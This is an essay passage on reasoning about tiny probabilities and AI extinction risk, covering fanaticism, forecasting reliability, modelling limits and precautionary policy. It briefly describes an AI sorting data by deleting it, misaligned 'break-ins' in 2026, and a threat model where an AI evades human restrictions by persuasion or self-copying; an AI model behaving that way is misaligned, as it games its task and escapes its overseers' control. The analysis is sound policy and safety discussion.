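In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely changes the odds, so each seems worth making. After 100 swaps, your ticket still has a 90% chance of working. After 50,000 swaps, it is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

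Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that you should accept every swap. A "timid" theory implies that you should refuse one of the swaps because of the tiny drop in probability, however many years the devil adds. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

Recklessness leads Pascal to hand over his wallet, and it has worse results when the possible reward is infinite. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares two uses for $2,000. One will certainly save somebody from malaria. The other pays for research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps 1 chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Maximising expected value means choosing the research, even if the $2,000 could instead save a billion people from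 malaria.

Timidity has strange results too. Suppose one rescue plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A second plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, so it is clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one person off the smaller. After a thousand changes in total, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change seems like an improvement, but a timid theory can imply that the final plan is no better than the original.

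Putting a limit on value also has the odd result that the value of helping people depends on faraway events. If the universe is already close to the limit because wonderful things happened long ago in other galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

Ignoring every outcome below a certain probability raises a different problem, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely it is described. An even chance of ten happy years can be described as one likely outcome or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas show that ignoring only the very best and very worst results avoids this problem, but the repaired theory is still timid.

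Wilkinson concludes that "fanaticism", his name for recklessness, is more plausible than the alternatives. He also argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about tiny probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. The study is a good reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, but it does little to show that fanaticism is true. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he prefers a middle position called "permissivism", on which being reasonable requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism.

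### Large risks and small contributions

We don't need to solve this puzzle before acting on a 1% or 10% risk. A 1% chance is 100 trillion times as large as the one Pascal gave the mugger, and homeowners insure against fires less likely than that. The American calculations in the previous section didn't depend on astronomical stakes, because they counted only people alive now.

Even if the risk from AI is large, one person's chance of preventing a disaster can be tiny. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 researchers working together could lower it to 9%. If they contribute equally, each lowers the risk by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people in the world, that saves 8,200 lives per researcher on average, yet each researcher will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. If all 10,000 ignored chances below 1 in 100,000 and therefore chose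 other work, the risk would stay at 10%.

Voting raises the same problem. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American election, and the better candidate would make each of 330 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,300 to the country on average, although it will almost certainly change nothing. The EA Forum entry uses voting to argue that work on large risks isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, since few people think voting is one. A sensible rule for ignoring small probabilities would consider the combined effect of all the voters or researchers. Petra Kosonen thinks people can ignore tiny probabilities and still care about the far future, according to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

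Safety engineering is a less exact comparison. If a backup valve prevents a crash on one flight in 10 million, it will prevent five crashes on average over 50 million flights. The engineer who designed it can expect to save lives because the small chance is repeated across so many flights, whereas humanity can go extinct only once.

The comparison with voting has a weakness too. A voter knows that an extra vote helps the chosen candidate, but a safety researcher can't be as sure of helping. If a project has two chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe and one in a million of causing one, it is well worth doing. If those numbers are reversed, it would be better not to start. Nobody can measure chances that small, so the case for one person's work depends on good reasons to think that this kind of work usually helps.

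### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The 10% in the example was also an assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for such a figure. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they look at, which is good enough for selling insurance. But no past event is similar enough to AI wiping out humanity. For example, we can't use the extinction of other animals to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

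Forecasters can also rely on a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

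That leaves personal judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can use forecasters' records to decide whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to score reliably better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

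This makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of those questions aren't about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens, we can suspect the forecaster of exaggerating, since the chance of no disasters would be only about 5% if the forecasts were right. But someone who exaggerates the risk of dam failures might not exaggerate the risk from AI, and few forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about disasters.

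Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in policy, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess about extinction isn't one. They think governments should instead choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to make extinction more likely.

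One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or low. Another reader doubted that the probability of disaster "by default" has a clear meaning for AI. Astronomers can work out where an asteroid will go if nobody deflects it, but companies already try to make their AI controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean.

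Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that governments regularly act on risks they can't measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He also thinks the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the whole doesn't. For example, AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system that researchers trained to sort data found that deleting it was the quickest method. Since people came to dominate the Earth, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying these estimates together.

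The precedents show that each part could happen, and some are evidence that it will. The break-ins of 2026 later added better evidence about misaligned behaviour. But turning these cases into a percentage still takes a lot of judgement. Carlsmith and Soares both multiplied probabilities for the steps of Carlsmith's argument, and Carlsmith got about 5% while Soares got about 77%.

### Risks that simple models leave out

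A mathematical model might settle the matter if records and expert judgement can't. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would have to include. It considers the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

They explain their method with an example in which Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice can't find out whether Bob is right by using a model in which the Moon stands still, even if that model is easy to solve.

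A model that tests the argument for extinction likewise has to include the things the argument is about. The AI must be able to take its surroundings apart for resources, and it must be possible for this to kill everyone. Human happiness or harm can't just be a labelled button, because part of the argument is that these are hard to specify. The AI must also have some way round people's restrictions, such as persuading somebody to help or copying itself. The eight-state world that Turner and colleagues used to study power-seeking contains no people, though it is simple enough to solve exactly.

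Each of these features makes a model harder to solve. Experiments have a different problem, because the most realistic one would be to build a very powerful AI and see what happens. Kovarik and colleagues therefore think that current science might be unable to show whether the danger is real. If so, the lack of a proof of danger is only weak evidence of safety. Safety would be hard to prove for the same reason. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into smaller problems that researchers could study with simpler models.

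*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can even fully list the relevant events for frontier AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. Economists, by contrast, use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for cases in which people know what might happen but not how likely it is. An incomplete list is a serious problem for an estimate that adds up every route to disaster. It matters less for the question of whether humanity will survive the century, which has only two answers, although forecasters may still miss routes to disaster or to safety.

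### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist and colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University, draws a more optimistic conclusion from uncertainty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He considers extinction one distant possibility among many, and thinks people who argue about it for long enough wrongly convince themselves that they can predict the future. He concludes that society should "take the plunge" with AI.

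In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers several defenses of Cowen. One starts from a low base rate, since people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions and none has killed everybody. He counters that our ancestors were replaced about a dozen times by a more intelligent species, which gives a base rate close to 100%. Both sets of examples are open to dispute, and choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument.

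Another defence fails for the same reason as counting an AI's possible goals. The defence is that extinction is only one of a hundred things that could happen, since the aliens might be missionaries or scientists or want to buy uranium, so the chance that they will kill us is only 1%. But anyone can make the chance as low as they like by inventing more harmless stories.

The last defence is to assume that a danger doesn't exist until someone proves it does. In early 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but nobody had yet done a study that could have found any.

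Cowen's essay contains a better argument, which Alexander mostly leaves out. Cowen imagines somebody asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of safety and slow change Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway. He adds that AI might help with other dangers, and that China could take the lead if the United States stopped. Cowen also supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it.

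This is a fair reason to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of stopping. But Cowen also expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, even though he has just said that nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical new technology.

As a reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out, radical uncertainty about AI would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. If you are 90% sure that the risk is practically zero, but think there is a 10% chance that the worried experts are right to put it at 10%, your overall estimate should be about 1%. To get it below one in a million, you would have to be more than 99.999% sure that those experts are wrong.

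Pessimists can't start from a convenient number either. Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. But if you learn that bloxors might be greeblic, plonkish or neither, and you know nothing else, the same rule seems to give each a probability of one third. Alexander doesn't use the rule to get his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot. His estimate is therefore a judgement, and someone who disagrees can ask for his reasons.

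A rule about the burden of proof determines who has to persuade whom before a government acts, but it doesn't provide or change the probability that AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. Someone else could place it on companies, because their products may endanger everyone.

### Precaution without an agreed probability

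Many governments already have a principle for acting under uncertainty. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak precautionary principle, and few people would object to it. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

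The legal scholar Cass Sunstein approves of smoke alarms and seat belts but rejects the strong precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing is risky too. The principle forbids building more capable AI, which might lead to a catastrophe, but it also forbids stopping, which might delay a cure for cancer or leave the world less prepared for a pandemic. Like Pascal, someone who follows the principle has to respond to every possible disaster, and almost every choice could lead to one.

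Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people focus on some risks and overlook others. They notice what they might lose more than what they might fail to gain, so a new machine seems more dangerous than the disease it could cure. They also pay too little attention to how likely a vivid disaster is.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower rule of taking special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And in some cases nobody can assign a probability to the worst outcome.

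Tokson applies a rule of this kind to AI. He recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is the least bad, and concludes that governments should regulate now. But he limits the rule to technologies with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, so governments would still have to estimate that risk. Without that limit, anyone following maximin would have to respond to the mugger's threats too. Maximin also gives no clear answer if extinction is possible with or without advanced AI. A world without it might, for example, fail to stop an engineered plague. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when people had little to gain by taking the risk, which is hard to claim about a technology that might cure diseases.

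Some precautions are cheap enough that people can agree on them without agreeing on the risk. Suppose estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone in the United States range from 0.1% to 10%, and a $1 billion system for investigating AI incidents would remove a thousandth of that risk. At $10 million a life, the system would be worth $3.3 billion on the lowest estimate and $330 billion on the highest, so it is worth more than it costs on every estimate. A slowdown that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $330 billion on the lowest estimate and $33 trillion on the highest, so whether to impose it depends on which estimate is right.

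Extinction risk can justify even the cheap incident system only if that risk is high enough. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the system would prevent an expected loss of only $3.3 million. It could still pay for itself by stopping $1 billion of ordinary theft and fraud, and it would then also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test of doing good even if the risk is negligible.

Reversible steps can also preserve the ability to prevent a harm later. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends paying for such an "option" when the harm would be irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose a government spends $2 billion on inspectors and equipment that would let it shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. If there is a 5% chance that they will be needed and would then prevent $100 billion of damage, the option is worth $5 billion. If the danger never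 appears, the government has lost $2 billion.

A company that is unsure whether to let anyone download a model can wait a year to release it, but it can't take back copies once people have them. This is a good reason to test the model first but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because delay can also do permanent harm. If the model would have helped doctors save 1,000 people during that year, those people will have died by the time it is released.

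If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, as some people believe, inspectors and incident reports are probably nowhere near enough. But a long halt to AI development would mean losing years of medical progress that could not be recovered. To decide whether a halt is worth that loss, governments have to judge how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the danger a halt would remove.
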